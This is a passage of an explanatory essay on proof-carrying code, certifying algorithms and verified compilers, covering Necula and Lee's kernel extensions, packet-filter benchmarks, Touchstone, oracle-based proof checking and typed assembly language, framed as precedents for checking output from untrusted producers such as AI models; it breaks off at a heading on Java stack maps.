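# Proof-carrying code and verified compilation as precedents for certifying the output of untrusted generators

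## How can a certificate replace trust in the producer?

Proof-carrying code and verified compilation let people rely on software without trusting its producer. With proof-carrying code, a program arrives with a formal proof that it obeys certain rules, and the recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program. In verified compilation, researchers prove once that a particular compiler, which translates what programmers write into instructions for a processor, never changes the meaning of what it translates. The earliest proof about a compiler dates from 1967 and covered only arithmetic expressions; proof-carrying code followed in the 1990s. Both methods address the problem of deciding whether to use a program, an answer or a proof of uncertain quality. AI models now produce all three in large quantities, which gives these methods a new use.

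The *producer* is the person or program that makes the output, such as a programmer, a compiler, a solver or an AI model. The *consumer* is the party that must decide whether to use it. To decide, the consumer needs a *specification*, a formal statement of what the output must satisfy. A specification that lists only what a program must never do, such as read memory it does not own, is a *safety policy*. The producer ships the output with a *certificate*, extra data that a program called the *checker* can use to verify that the output meets the specification. The checker then accepts or rejects the output.

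### A worked example

Take a consumer who wants the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, the largest whole number that divides both. A program of unknown origin returns 21. On its own that answer is worth as much as the program is, and the consumer knows nothing about the program. But the program also returns two coefficients, −3 and 7, and with these the consumer can do some arithmetic:

- 1071 = 21 × 51 and 462 = 21 × 22
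- 1071 × (−3) + 462 × 7 = −3213 + 3234 = 21

The first line shows that 21 is a common divisor of 1071 and 462, and the second shows that no common divisor is larger. Any number d that divides both 1071 and 462 also divides every multiple of either, so it divides −3 × 1071 + 7 × 462. That sum is 21, so d cannot exceed 21.

This argument does not depend on how the program found its answer. The program may have guessed, or it may have run the extended Euclidean algorithm, which divides repeatedly (1071 = 2 × 462 + 147, then 462 = 3 × 147 + 21, then 147 = 7 × 21) and then works backwards from 21 = 462 − 3 × 147 = 462 − 3 × (1071 − 2 × 462) to get the coefficients −3 and 7. A wrong answer fails at least one of the two checks. A program that returned 42 could supply −6 and 14, which do combine to 42, but 42 does not divide 1071. A program that returned 7 would pass the division test but could not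 supply valid coefficients, because every combination of 1071 and 462 is a multiple of 21. Someone who intercepted the message and replaced −3 and 7 with 19 and −44 would do no harm, since those coefficients also give 21.

In *Certifying Algorithms*, McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) call an algorithm certifying if it returns, with each output, a certificate that this particular output is correct. The idea is very old (al-Khwarizmi's book on algebra has a partial check for multiplication), and by 2010 they knew of more than a hundred examples. They stress how little the consumer has to understand. A program that computes the greatest common divisor of two numbers, for example, can also return integer coefficients that express the divisor as a combination of those numbers. The consumer needs to understand why a common divisor with such coefficients must be the greatest, which takes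 a few lines to prove, but not why coefficients exist for every pair of numbers, which is a separate theorem. The certificate covers only this pair and gives no reason to believe the program's next answer.

### Why checking can be easier than finding

A certificate for a greatest common divisor saves the consumer little work, since Euclid's method is quick and easy to program. *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2011) gives an example where the saving is much larger. A dating service has a list of clients and a list of possible couples, and it wants to arrange as many dates as it can with no client on more than one. If a program proposes five dates, the service needs to know whether six are possible. Trying every combination would take too long for a long list, and Jack Edmonds's efficient algorithm is hard to program correctly.

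Edmonds's algorithm can, however, also label each client with a whole number, 0 or higher, so that every possible couple either includes a client labelled 1 or joins two clients who share a label of 2 or more. Suppose four clients are labelled 1, three are labelled 2 and the rest are labelled 0. Each client can go on at most one date, so the four labelled 1 account for at most four dates. Any other date must pair two of the three clients labelled 2, which allows only one more. The five dates on offer are therefore the most anyone could arrange. A checker goes through the list of couples once and does some counting. Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher applied this principle to LEDA, a widely used library of algorithms. According to McConnell and colleagues, LEDA's program for finding the best arrangement has 280 lines and its checker has 26.

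In such cases the producer has done a search, and the certificate records only what the search found, so the consumer skips the dead ends. Still, checking is not guaranteed to be fast. Deciding whether a network stays connected after the loss of any two nodes can be done in time proportional to the size of the network, but the best certifying method that McConnell and colleagues could cite in 2010 took time proportional to the square of the number of nodes. They also show that if a yes-or-no problem always has short, quickly checkable certificates for both answers, it belongs to a restricted class (the problems in both NP and coNP). Few complexity theorists expect this class to include the hardest search problems, for which certificates can grow very long.

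A checker could confirm every step in a full log of the producer's run, but the consumer would still need a proof that the program's method is correct before concluding that the answer is right. A certificate is meant to make that proof unnecessary, so a log cannot replace one.

### Soundness and completeness

A checker is *sound* if no certificate can make it accept an output that violates the specification, even a certificate from an adversary who has read the checker's code. It is *complete* if every output that meets the specification has some certificate that it accepts. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) defines both properties for a checker that may question the producer and make random choices. Soundness then means that, for every input, the checker accepts any wrong answer with probability at most some small number s, whatever the producer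 does and however much computing power it has. Completeness means that some honest producer can get every correct answer accepted with probability 1. The checker must also run fast, or the consumer might as well compute the answer directly.

The two properties do not matter equally, because the consumer will use a bad output if the checker accepts it, but will lose only some time if the checker rejects a good one, and can ask again. A rejected output may still be correct. For example, a program that returned 21 with the coefficients −3 and 8 would have the right answer but a useless certificate, because that combination comes to 483.

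For many specifications, no checker can accept every good output and reject every bad one. Whether two programs always behave alike, for example, is undecidable, meaning no algorithm answers the question correctly in every case. As Leroy points out in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, any sound program that compares them must therefore sometimes reject programs that do behave alike. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a checker that rejects everything is sound. Leroy similarly describes a compiler that reports an error on every program as "verified, although useless". So a proof of soundness should come with a measurement of how often the checker accepts good outputs.

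Amit and colleagues measured this for the greatest common divisor. They trained small transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, on pairs of numbers up to 10,000. A network trained to give only answers was right 99.8% of the time. A second, trained to give proofs as well, was right 98.6% of the time and passed the check 96.7% of the time (an earlier version of the training reached 60.3%), so about two answers in a hundred were correct but rejected. The second network is less accurate on average, but its user can discard every answer that fails the check and rely on the rest, while the user of the first cannot tell which two answers in a thousand are wrong.

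### What the consumer still trusts

Certificates move trust from the producer to the *trusted base*, which excludes the producer and consists of everything that must be right for an accepted output to be good. In the example with 1071 and 462, the trusted base contains the definition of a greatest common divisor, the short argument about d, the code of the checker, and the compiler and processor that run it. It also includes the easily overlooked requirement that the checker work from the consumer's own copy of the question. McConnell and colleagues give the case of a sorting program. If the checker only tested whether the returned list was in order, a program that always returned 1, 2, 3 would pass, so the checker must also compare the list with the original input.

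Mathematical proofs are the most general kind of certificate. In a proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq (until recently Coq) or Isabelle, people or other programs write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language that a machine can check. Every proof must pass the kernel checker, a small part of the proof assistant. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, explain that the procedures that build proofs in Coq may work in any way, and may even call outside programs, without enlarging the trusted base, because the kernel checker examines the finished proof. Course notes from MIT classify everything in Lean outside the kernel checker, including code from language models, as "untrusted search".

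A kernel checker determines whether a theorem has a valid proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* emphasises that what the theorem means is a separate question, and a human reader has to answer it. The same manual distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which may exploit bugs in the system, and it groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with the malicious ones. This is a sensible default, because a consumer who designs for a hostile producer has also covered the careless one. However, checkers have had bugs, and a hostile producer will look for them.

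### Signatures, sandboxes and reputation

People run foreign code every day without certificates, usually on one of three other grounds. The most common is a cryptographic signature, which establishes who made a program and that nobody has altered it since. Necula objects in *Proof-Carrying Code* that this rests on personal authority, and that trusted people, or the compilers they write, sometimes make errors or act maliciously. A certificate instead establishes something about the program itself, without identifying its author. It needs no signature against tampering, because any change to the program or the proof either causes a rejection or leaves a program that still meets the specification.

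A sandbox confines the program while it runs. The operating system may give it a separate region of memory, or an interpreter may execute it one instruction at a time and check each access. Unlike certificates, this requires no work from the producer and can be used on programs nobody has analysed, but it adds overhead to every run. Necula's example is the packet filter, a small program that sits inside the operating-system kernel and picks out the network messages an application wants. The standard design interpreted such filters and checked their memory accesses as they ran. Filters in hand-written machine code, with a safety proof that the system checked once beforehand, ran ten times as fast. A sandbox also does not prevent wrong answers, such as a program returning 7 instead of 21 for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462.

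The remaining basis for trust is reputation, and LEDA shows how it fails. In 1991 the library gained a program for deciding whether a network can be drawn with no two lines crossing. The program followed a well-known algorithm with a well-known proof of correctness, and users accepted its answers partly for that reason. In 1993 a researcher sent Mehlhorn and Näher a drawing of a network that the program had reported was impossible to draw without crossings. They needed some days to find the bug, which was in the code rather than the algorithm. They concluded that a yes or no was not enough for such a question, and later versions return either a plan for the drawing or a specific part of the network that makes one impossible.

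### Three designs

Attaching a certificate to each output is one way to avoid having to trust the producer. Leroy compares three such methods for compilers, and his comparison also applies to other producers.

A *certifying compiler* emits machine code together with a proof that the code meets a specification. The consumer checks the proof and has to trust only the checker and the specification. That specification normally concerns the machine code alone, for instance that it never accesses memory it should not, so the proof does not show that the code does what the programmer wrote. If the compiler turned a payroll program into a safe program that did nothing, the proof would still pass the check.

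*Translation validation* closes that gap by checking the output of each compilation against its input. A validator examines the source program S and the machine code C, and accepts C only if it can establish that C preserves the meaning of S. Because the compiler need not supply a proof, the validator must do more of the reasoning itself, by static analysis or automatic theorem proving, and the trusted code is usually larger than a proof checker. If validation fails, compilation stops. *Formal Verification of Compilers*, a set of slides from the Hasp Project, acknowledges this risk: "we must hope it seldom fail-stops!"

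The output of a *verified compiler* doesn't need to be checked at each run, because someone has already proved that for every source program S and compiled code C, if the compiler turns S into C without reporting an error, then C preserves the meaning of S. The proof has to follow the compiler's actual code, so the compiler must be what the same slides call a "white box", and the people doing the proof probably wrote it themselves. A validator can often treat the compiler as a black box.

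These designs can be converted into one another. If a validator that has been proved sound checks everything an unverified compiler emits, and every rejection is reported as an error, the combination satisfies Leroy's definition of a verified compiler, because that definition always permits reporting an error. McConnell and colleagues show that any deterministic program with a formal proof of correctness can be made certifying by using its own text, the proof and a record of the run as the certificate, though they do not recommend this in practice. The choice between the designs therefore depends mostly on effort and access. A proof about the producer takes a great deal of work once and may need redoing when the producer changes, while checking each output takes some work every time but remains valid however the producer changes. Nobody can yet read the inner workings of a large neural network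 well enough to prove such a theorem about it, so checking each output is the practical option.

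## How did the first proof-carrying code work?

George Necula and Peter Lee, computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, designed proof-carrying code for applications that want to run some of their own code inside the operating-system kernel. Code runs faster there, because the machine switches less often between the application and the operating-system kernel, but a single stray write can damage every other program's data. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, describe a procedure with four steps:

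1. The consumer, here the operating-system kernel, publishes a safety policy.
2. The producer writes a program in machine code and computes from it a *verification condition*, a logical formula whose truth implies that the program obeys the policy. The producer proves the formula and ships the proof with the program.
3. The consumer computes the verification condition again, from the program it received, and checks that the enclosed proof proves this formula.
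4. If the check succeeds, the consumer runs the program directly on the processor, as often as it likes, with no further checks.

Necula and Lee won a best paper award for this work. In January 1997, less than three months after the first paper appeared, Necula published proofs of the main theorems and a fuller treatment of loops.

### What the consumer publishes

A safety policy has to define unsafe behaviour precisely enough for someone to prove that a program avoids it. Necula and Lee define an abstract machine, an idealised version of the DEC Alpha, a 64-bit processor of the time. Its state consists of the registers (the processor's fast storage slots), the memory and the position of the current instruction. A rule for each kind of instruction gives the next state. The rules match the real processor's behaviour, except that a load from address a has a next state only if readable(a) is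 true, and a store to address a only if writable(a) is true. When a program attempts a forbidden access, no rule applies and the machine blocks. A program is safe if it can never block.

A real Alpha does not make these tests and would carry out the forbidden access. But if someone has proved that every test would succeed, the real processor behaves exactly like the abstract machine, and the consumer can run the code on it at full speed.

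The readable and writable addresses depend on the task, so the policy includes a *precondition*, a formula that the consumer guarantees to be true whenever it calls the program. The policy also contains the rules for computing the verification condition and the rules of logic and arithmetic that a proof may use. It can also include a *postcondition*, which must be true when the program returns. Necula and Lee suggest using one to ensure that a program releases any lock it has taken.

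The abstract machine leaves out the processor's pipeline, cache, timing and interrupts, because a complete description would be very complex and hard to trust. The guarantee therefore covers only what the abstract machine models. For example, a program that leaked secrets through its timing could still pass.

### Computing the condition backwards

The method for computing verification conditions goes back to Robert Floyd's work in the 1960s. It works backwards from the last instruction. For each instruction, it takes the condition Q that must be true afterwards and produces the condition that must be true before. In the rules below, m is the memory and m[a] is the word stored at address a.

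| Instruction | What must be true before it |
|---|---|
| Load the word at address a into register d | readable(a), and Q with m[a] in place of d |
| Store register s at address a | writable(a), and Q with the updated memory in place of m |
| Go to line L if register s is 0 | If s = 0, the condition at L; if s ≠ 0, the condition at the next line |

The replacement in the load rule works because register d contains m[a] after the load. If Q is "d ≠ 0", for instance, Q is true after the load exactly when m[a] ≠ 0 before it. An addition needs only a replacement, without an address test. At a return instruction, the condition is the postcondition, or "true" if the policy has none.

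One pass thus produces a condition on the program's starting state. The verification condition for the whole program is that the precondition implies this condition for all register values and memory contents.

### One entry in a table

Necula and Lee illustrate the method with an operating-system kernel that keeps a table with an entry for each user process. An entry consists of two 8-byte words, a tag and a data word. A process may install code to work on its own entry. The code may read both words, but it may write to the data word only if the tag is not zero, and it may never write to the tag. When the operating-system kernel calls the code, register r0 contains the address of the tag, and the data word lies 8 bytes further on. The precondition has four parts:

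- r0 is a valid register value, from 0 to 2⁶⁴ − 1
- readable(r0)
- readable(r0 + 8)
- m[r0] ≠ 0 ⇒ writable(r0 + 8)

Leaving the other entries out of the precondition is enough to protect them, because no producer can prove that an access to them is safe without a statement that their addresses are readable or writable.

One example is a four-line program that copies a non-zero tag into the data word. The table lists its lines from last to first, which is the order the computation follows.

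| Line | Instruction | What must be true before it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Return | true |
| 3 | Store r1 at address r0 + 8 | writable(r0 + 8) |
| 2 | Go to line 4 if r1 is 0 | r1 ≠ 0 ⇒ writable(r0 + 8) |
| 1 | Load the word at address r0 into r1 | readable(r0) ∧ (m[r0] ≠ 0 ⇒ writable(r0 + 8)) |

At line 2, the full rule also gives "r1 = 0 ⇒ true", which can be omitted because it is always true. At line 1, the rule for the load replaces r1 in the condition with m[r0], so the condition refers only to things the precondition describes. The proof is very short because readable(r0) is the second part of the precondition and the remaining implication is the fourth part.

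Without line 2, the condition writable(r0 + 8) would pass up to the load unchanged, and the starting condition would be readable(r0) ∧ writable(r0 + 8). The precondition does not imply this, because the tag could be 0 and the data word read-only. All four parts of the precondition would then be true, the fourth because it requires nothing when the tag is 0, but writable(r0 + 8) would be false. The verification condition fails in this case, so it has no proof if the proof rules are sound. The abstract machine would block at the store, and a real Alpha would overwrite protected data.

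The consumer would also reject the version without line 2 if it came from a process whose tag was never zero, even though the code would do no harm there. The precondition does not include the fact that the tag is nonzero, so a proof cannot use it.

The program in the 1996 paper is longer and deliberately awkward. It adds 1 to the data word if the tag permits, but it loads the data before checking the tag, reuses r0 for something else, and reaches the tag by going back 8 bytes from the address of the data. Its verification condition therefore contains the expression r0 + 8 − 8. Arithmetic on the Alpha wraps around at 2⁶⁴, so this expression equals r0 only if r0 was initially a valid register value, which the first part of the precondition guarantees. A simple automatic prover found the whole proof, and the consumer's checker validated it in 1.4 milliseconds. Necula and Lee wanted to show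 that reordering instructions and reusing registers, as optimising compilers and expert programmers do, causes little trouble for the proof, because the verification condition tracks values largely regardless of which registers hold them.

Necula proves the method sound by following a run of the program one step at a time. Suppose the condition for the current instruction is true in the current state. If the instruction is a load, that condition includes readable(a), so the abstract machine does not block. The rest of the condition ensures that the next instruction's condition is true in the next state. Similar arguments cover the other instructions. Since the precondition makes the first instruction's condition true, the condition for every instruction the program reaches is also true, and the abstract machine never blocks.

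### Loops

The backward computation fails if a program can jump back to an earlier line, because the condition at the top of a loop then depends on itself. The producer therefore attaches an *invariant* to each loop, a formula that must be true every time the program reaches a certain point in the loop. The computation stops when it reaches that point and uses the invariant as the condition there. The producer must then also prove that the invariant implies the condition computed for the instruction after it.

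Necula's 1997 example is a function in Alpha assembly language that adds up a list whose elements are integers or pairs of integers. Programs in Standard ML, a language whose type system rules out invalid memory accesses, can call such functions, but they lose this protection if the function misuses memory. The ML compiler in the example represents an empty list as 0 and any other list as the address of two words, the first for an element and the second for the rest of the list. The invariant for the loop is that one register contains a list and another, the running total, contains an integer. The producer has to prove three things:

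- The invariant is true when the loop starts. The precondition provides the list, and the total starts at 0, which is an integer.
- Each pass through the loop preserves it. The program has just tested that the list is not 0, and by the policy's typing rules both words of a non-empty list are readable and the second contains another list.
- When the list runs out, the invariant implies the postcondition, which is that the result is an integer.

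Together these form a proof by induction on the number of passes.

The invariants come from the producer, so the consumer cannot assume they are correct. Necula explains in a later textbook chapter that the consumer can use them anyway because the producer, who may assume an invariant while proving the rest of the loop safe, must also prove it each time the program reaches that point. An invariant stating that every address is readable would make the loop body easy to prove safe, but the producer could never prove that it held at the start. The invariant "true" would be easy to prove but would not help prove the loop body safe.

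For programs with loops, the theorem guarantees that the program makes no forbidden memory access and that, if the program finishes, the postcondition is true. A program that loops forever without accessing forbidden memory therefore satisfies the theorem. Such a program could be a serious problem inside an operating-system kernel, and a consumer who wants to exclude it needs a stricter policy.

### Checking proofs by checking types

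The consumer must trust the proof checker, so it should be small. Necula and Lee wrote their proofs in the Edinburgh Logical Framework, a small typed language for describing logics. In an ordinary programming language, a type checker makes sure that a function that expects a number does not receive a piece of text. In this language every formula P has a type of its own, written pf P, and the objects of that type are the proofs of P. Each proof rule becomes a constant that works like a function:

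- **and-intro** takes an object of type pf P and one of type pf R, and gives an object of type pf (P ∧ R).
- **imp-elim** takes an object of type pf (P ⇒ R) and one of type pf P, and gives an object of type pf R.
- **imp-intro** takes a function that turns any object of type pf P into one of type pf R, and gives an object of type pf (P ⇒ R).

For the four-line table program, let u stand for a proof of the precondition, and let second(u) and fourth(u) stand for the steps that extract its second and fourth parts. Leaving out the details about "for all" and about valid register values, the complete proof is

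imp-intro(u ↦ and-intro(second(u), fourth(u)))

The type checker infers that second(u) has type pf readable(r0) and that fourth(u) has type pf (m[r0] ≠ 0 ⇒ writable(r0 + 8)). The whole expression therefore has the type corresponding to the verification condition, so the checker accepts it. If the producer sent the same proof with the program that lacks line 2, the checker would require an object of type pf writable(r0 + 8) in place of fourth(u), and the types would not match. The usual scope rules for local variables also apply to u, so a proof cannot use an assumption outside the part of the argument that makes it.

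This works only if every object with the right type corresponds to a real proof. Necula proves that proofs in first-order logic correspond one to one with well-typed objects in a standard form. He also restricts the language to a fragment without general comparison of types, which can make checking in the full language take exponential time.

Necula and Lee's checker was about five pages of C, and they point out that anyone who distrusts it can write another. They used the same checker for the ML functions and for the network programs described below, with a different list of constants for each policy. The consumer must also trust the program that computes the verification condition, and Necula concedes in his textbook chapter that this makes the design somewhat less trustworthy than one with a minimal verifier.

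### What happens if someone tampers with the program

The consumer computes the verification condition from the program it received, so an attacker cannot supply an easier formula. Suppose an attacker intercepts the four-line table program and removes line 2. The new verification condition requires the data word to be writable whatever the tag is. The old proof does not prove this, so the consumer rejects the program. If the attacker changes the proof instead, the result either fails the type check or proves a different formula, and the consumer rejects it.

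Some changes do get through. If an attacker edits line 3 to store register r5 instead of r1, the verification condition stays the same, because it depends on where the program writes, not what it writes. The old proof is therefore still valid, and the consumer runs the altered program. This program is as safe as the original, since it writes only to the data word and only when the tag is not zero, but it writes a different number from the one the author intended. That number could even be a value the operating-system kernel had left in r5. An attacker could also replace both the program and the proof with new ones that pass, since the scheme lets anyone supply them.

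Necula and Lee call such programs "completely tamper-proof", which is true with respect to the safety policy. A consumer who needs the author's exact program still needs a signature, and one who cares about the value in the data word needs a specification that covers it.

### The packet filters

The main experiment used packet filters, small programs that select the network messages, or packets, an application wants. A filter runs on every packet, and the network carried about 1,000 packets a second, so speed matters. Necula and Lee took their safety policy from the Berkeley Packet Filter, the widely used interpreter that served as their main comparison. The policy lets a filter read the packet and a 16-byte scratch area but write only to the scratch area. The filter must not change certain registers, and it may only jump forward, which guarantees that it finishes.

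The precondition includes a minimum packet length of 64 bytes, the minimum on an Ethernet network, so a filter can read anything in the first 64 bytes without testing the packet's length. The filter for TCP packets (which carry most web and email traffic) looks for a port number, whose position depends on the length of an earlier header and can be as far as 76 bytes into the packet. The filter must therefore check that the packet is long enough before reading the port number, just as the table program must test the tag.

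Necula and Lee wrote four filters by hand in Alpha assembly language:

| Packets the filter accepts | Instructions | Program with proof (bytes) | Validation time (ms) | Memory for validation (KB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 | 5.5 |
| IP packets from a given network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 | 8.7 |
| IP or ARP packets between two given networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 | 24.6 |
| TCP packets for a given port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 | 15.1 |

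The proofs were about three times as large as the code. To compare speeds, Necula and Lee used a 175 MHz Alpha processor to run the filters and three alternatives on a recording of 200,000 packets from a busy network at their university.

The Berkeley Packet Filter took about ten times as long to run as the filters with proofs. Filters written in Modula-3, a language with a safe subset whose compiler adds checks on array accesses, took about twice as long, according to Necula. The compiler could not remove many of these checks because Modula-3's type system cannot express that packets are at least 64 bytes long. The filters with proofs ran about 25% faster than filters protected by software fault isolation, which inserts checking instructions into finished machine code.

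Part of the speed advantage over the Berkeley Packet Filter and Modula-3 comes from comparing hand-tuned assembly language with an interpreter and with compiled code, rather than from avoiding run-time checks. The comparison with software fault isolation better isolates the effect of the checks, because Necula and Lee added them to their own assembly code. However, they loosened the policy for this comparison, letting a filter read a whole 2,048-byte block of memory even if the packet was shorter. Enforcing the original policy exactly would probably have slowed the filters more, so 25% may be an underestimate.

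The filters with proofs were slower to start, because the consumer had to validate the proof before the first packet. For the TCP filter, the time saved per packet made up for the delay after 1,200 packets compared with the Berkeley Packet Filter, 10,500 compared with Modula-3 and 28,000 compared with software fault isolation. At 1,000 packets a second, that means roughly 1, 10 and 28 seconds. Proofs therefore save time mainly for code that runs often.

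Necula and Lee also proved that the filters protected by software fault isolation were safe, with proofs of about the same size. A consumer can therefore use the ordinary proof checker to confirm that the run-time checks in such a filter were inserted correctly.

### The main obstacle

Packet filters are short and have no loops, so their proofs were easy to find. Necula and Lee used their own prover, "admittedly a toy", which took 5 to 10 seconds per filter. When it could not finish a proof, the programmer had to supply a fact of arithmetic, for example that r1 > 0 implies r1 ≥ 0, which the prover then kept as an axiom. The consumer has to accept these axioms too, and a single false one could allow an unsafe program to pass the check. Necula admits he chose the arithmetic rules "a bit haphazardly", and notes that widespread use would require all consumers to adopt the same logic.

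Proofs were much harder to generate for code with loops. Necula and Lee tried a routine that computes the checksum of an IP packet header. It had 39 instructions, eight of them in the loop, and ran twice as fast as the C version in the Alpha's own operating system. With its proof it took up 1,610 bytes, and validation took 3.6 milliseconds. The consumer's side handled the loop well, but the prover could not find the invariant, so Necula and Lee had to write it by hand. For assembly-language programs in general, they called the need for invariants "the main obstacle in automating the generation of proofs".

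No algorithm can tell, for every verification condition, whether a proof exists. A producer who gets stuck can change the program instead. For instance, adding a test before a difficult array access makes that access easy to prove safe, just as the test of the tag justified the store in the table program. Such changes slow the program, but Necula and Lee did not need them in any of their examples.

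Proof size was also a concern. The rule for branches uses the conditions on both paths, so when two paths meet again, the condition for everything after that point appears twice. Twenty such branches in a row could produce over a million copies. This problem did not arise in any of the experiments, perhaps because people rarely write such code by hand. A code producer can also limit the growth by placing invariants between the branches.

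Necula doubted that proving finished machine code safe in this way would scale to programs of realistic size. He thought it more promising to have a compiler write the proof. A program in a safe language is safe because its types are correct, and the compiler could translate this reason into a proof about the machine code while compiling the program.

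## Who writes the proof?

A compiler for a type-safe language establishes many of the facts needed for a safety proof as it compiles. It checks that the source program uses every value according to its type, and before it removes a run-time test to make the program faster, it establishes that the test could never fail. Most compilers then discard these findings, but a certifying compiler passes them on with the machine code.

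### Touchstone

Necula and Lee (1998), in *The Design and Implementation of a Certifying Compiler*, describe Touchstone, which translates a type-safe subset of C into Alpha assembly language. The subset has no casts or pointer arithmetic, and the language requires a test of every array index. One of their examples adds up an array of integers:

`for (i = 0; i < length(a); i++) s += a[i];`

Reading a[i] is safe if i is at least 0 and less than the length of the array. Touchstone removes the test for both. The loop's own condition gives the upper bound, and the lower bound follows because i starts at 0 and only ever increases. In the machine code, register a0 contains the address of the array, a1 its length, t0 the index and v0 the running total. The compiler attaches this invariant to the loop:

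v0 : int ∧ t0 ≥ 0

It also writes a precondition, that a0 is the address of an array of a1 integers. Each integer takes up 4 bytes, so the verification condition for the loop includes

t0 ≥ 0 ∧ t0 < a1 ⇒ readable(a0 + 4 × t0)

which follows at once from the policy's rule for reading arrays.

Necula and Lee had written the invariant for their checksum routine by hand. Touchstone's invariants consist mostly of the types of the registers in use, which a compiler tracks anyway. A separate automatic prover then finds the proof. Such provers often fail on general mathematics, but this one only has to repeat arithmetic that a simpler analysis inside the compiler has already done.

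Necula and Lee tested Touchstone on eight small C programs, including three image filters, a sorting routine and a decompression routine. On average, the compiled programs ran about 10% faster than those from the GNU C compiler and about 12% slower than those from the Alpha manufacturer's compiler, although neither of those compilers inserted array-bounds checks. The annotations were 30% of the size of the code, and the proofs were two and a half times its size. Compilation took 72% of the total time, proving took 22%, and the consumer's two tasks, computing the verification condition and checking the proof, took the remaining 6%.

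Touchstone could not remove every test. It examined one function at a time, so three of the programs needed a one-line precondition from the programmer about a function's arguments. In the decompression routine and a text-search program, the indices came from tables built at run time. Proving them in range would have taken a complicated argument about the whole program, so the compiler left those tests in. Certifying compilation is dependable because the compiler can always keep a test that it cannot prove unnecessary.

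The proofs also helped to debug the compiler, which took only three person-months to develop. Necula and Lee report that the certifier caught many errors and missed one, which changed a program's meaning without breaking type safety. They could count only the errors they found, so others of the same kind may have remained.

### Java, and proofs that were too large

Necula and Lee next turned to Java, working with Christopher Colby at Cedilla Systems. *A Proof-Carrying Code Architecture for Java* (Colby, Lee and Necula, 2000) presents a compiler that turns Java class files, the form in which people distribute Java programs, into Intel machine code with a proof of type safety. The compiler handled objects, exceptions and floating-point arithmetic, but not yet threads or loading new classes while a program runs. It left the tests for array bounds and null pointers in the machine code. The safety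 policy, essentially Java's type system, took about 150 proof rules. In the talk *Oracle-Based Checking of Untrusted Software*, Necula (2001) reported scaling the method to Java programs of up to 100,000 lines.

Explicit proofs did not scale well to such programs because of their size, as Necula (2001), in *A Scalable Architecture for Proof-Carrying Code*, acknowledges. Proofs of type safety involve little mathematics but a great many steps, and the logical framework made each step wordy. In its full notation, and-intro takes four arguments: two formulas, then a proof of each. A complete proof of F ⇒ (F ∧ F) is

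imp-intro(F, F ∧ F, u : pf F ↦ and-intro(F, F, u, u))

This proof contains six copies of F, while the statement has three, and F may be very long. For a conjunction of n copies of F, the number of copies in the proof grows at least as fast as n log n and can reach n²/2.

Most of these copies are unnecessary, because the consumer has already computed the formula that the proof must establish. Necula and Lee (1998), in *Efficient Representation and Validation of Proofs*, therefore let the producer leave gaps:

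imp-intro(∗, ∗, u : ∗ ↦ and-intro(∗, ∗, u, u))

The checker fills in the gaps as it goes. Since imp-intro proves formulas of the form P ⇒ R, matching this form to F ⇒ (F ∧ F) gives P = F and R = F ∧ F. Then u must be a proof of F, and and-intro must produce F ∧ F, which determines the last two gaps. Everything the checker fills in comes from the consumer's own verification condition, so it needs no further checking. In their experiments, this reduced proofs from several megabytes to tens of kilobytes.

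A proof with gaps still names the rule for every step, even when only one rule could apply. In *Oracle-based checking of untrusted software*, Necula and Rahul (2001) replaced the proof checker with a small search program that starts from the verification condition and looks for rules that could produce it, then for rules that could produce what those rules require, and so on. The producer sends only an *oracle string*, a sequence of bits that selects a rule when more than one fits. Two bits can select one of four rules, and no bits are needed when only one rule fits. The consumer doesn't need to trust the string, because a wrong bit cannot add a rule that the policy lacks. It may send the search into a dead end, and the consumer then rejects the producer's program.

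For Java programs, oracle strings averaged 12% of the size of the machine code. Necula and Rahul call this a thirtyfold improvement over earlier proofs, which implies that those proofs were about 3.6 times the size of the code. Colby and colleagues had already reported proofs of 10–40% of the code size for Java, so the thirtyfold figure probably refers to an older encoding. Wu, Appel and Stump (2003) point out in *Foundational Proof Checkers with Small Witnesses* that the Java system also sent the class files, which describe the types of every method, and that the published figure for the oracle strings leaves them out. Even so, by 2001 certificates for type safety were small enough to ship.

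### Types in place of proofs

A certificate for type safety can be simpler still. *From system F to Typed Assembly Language* (Morrisett, Walker and colleagues, 1998) presents an assembly language with its own type system. The producer annotates the code with types, and the consumer type-checks it, with no separate proof. *TALx86* (Morrisett, Crary and colleagues) extends the idea to a large part of the instruction set of Intel's 32-bit processors.

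The introductory example adds the whole numbers from 1 to n, with n initially in register ecx. The type B4 means a 4-byte integer. Each label names a place that other instructions can jump to and lists the types the registers must have on arrival.

| Label | Types required on arrival | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | ecx: B4 | Copy ecx to eax; add 1 to eax; set ebx to 0; go to *test* |
| *body* | eax: B4, ebx: B4 | Add eax to ebx; continue to *test* |
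| *test* | eax: B4, ebx: B4 | Subtract 1 from eax; go to *body* if eax > 0 |

The checker reads each block once. In the opening block, eax receives an integer from ecx and still holds an integer after the program adds 1, and ebx receives 0. The jump to *test* therefore meets the label's requirements. The checker then examines *test*, assuming only that eax and ebx contain integers, and confirms that they still do at the jump to *body*. The types at a label thus serve as a loop invariant. If the opening block put an address in eax instead, the checker would reject the program at the next instruction, because the rules do not allow a program to add 1 to an address.

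This code can be made into a function by having the caller put a return address in register ebp. The address has type {eax: B4}, which means that the code there expects an integer in eax. After the loop, the function copies the total from ebx to eax and jumps to that address. Morrisett and colleagues note that the jump would pass the check even without the copy, since eax would still contain an integer. But that integer would be the loop counter, which is 0 after the loop, so the function would return 0 for every positive n.

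Types also express less about memory than Necula and Lee's formulas do. A type such as {eax: B4} cannot express that an index is less than the length of an array, so programs in the small C-like language that Morrisett and colleagues compiled check array indices at run time. Touchstone could remove many such checks because its invariants included arithmetic. Keeping the checks means that the consumer of typed assembly language needs no prover or proof rules for arithmetic, and the producer needs only a compiler that preserves types.

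### Stack maps in Java

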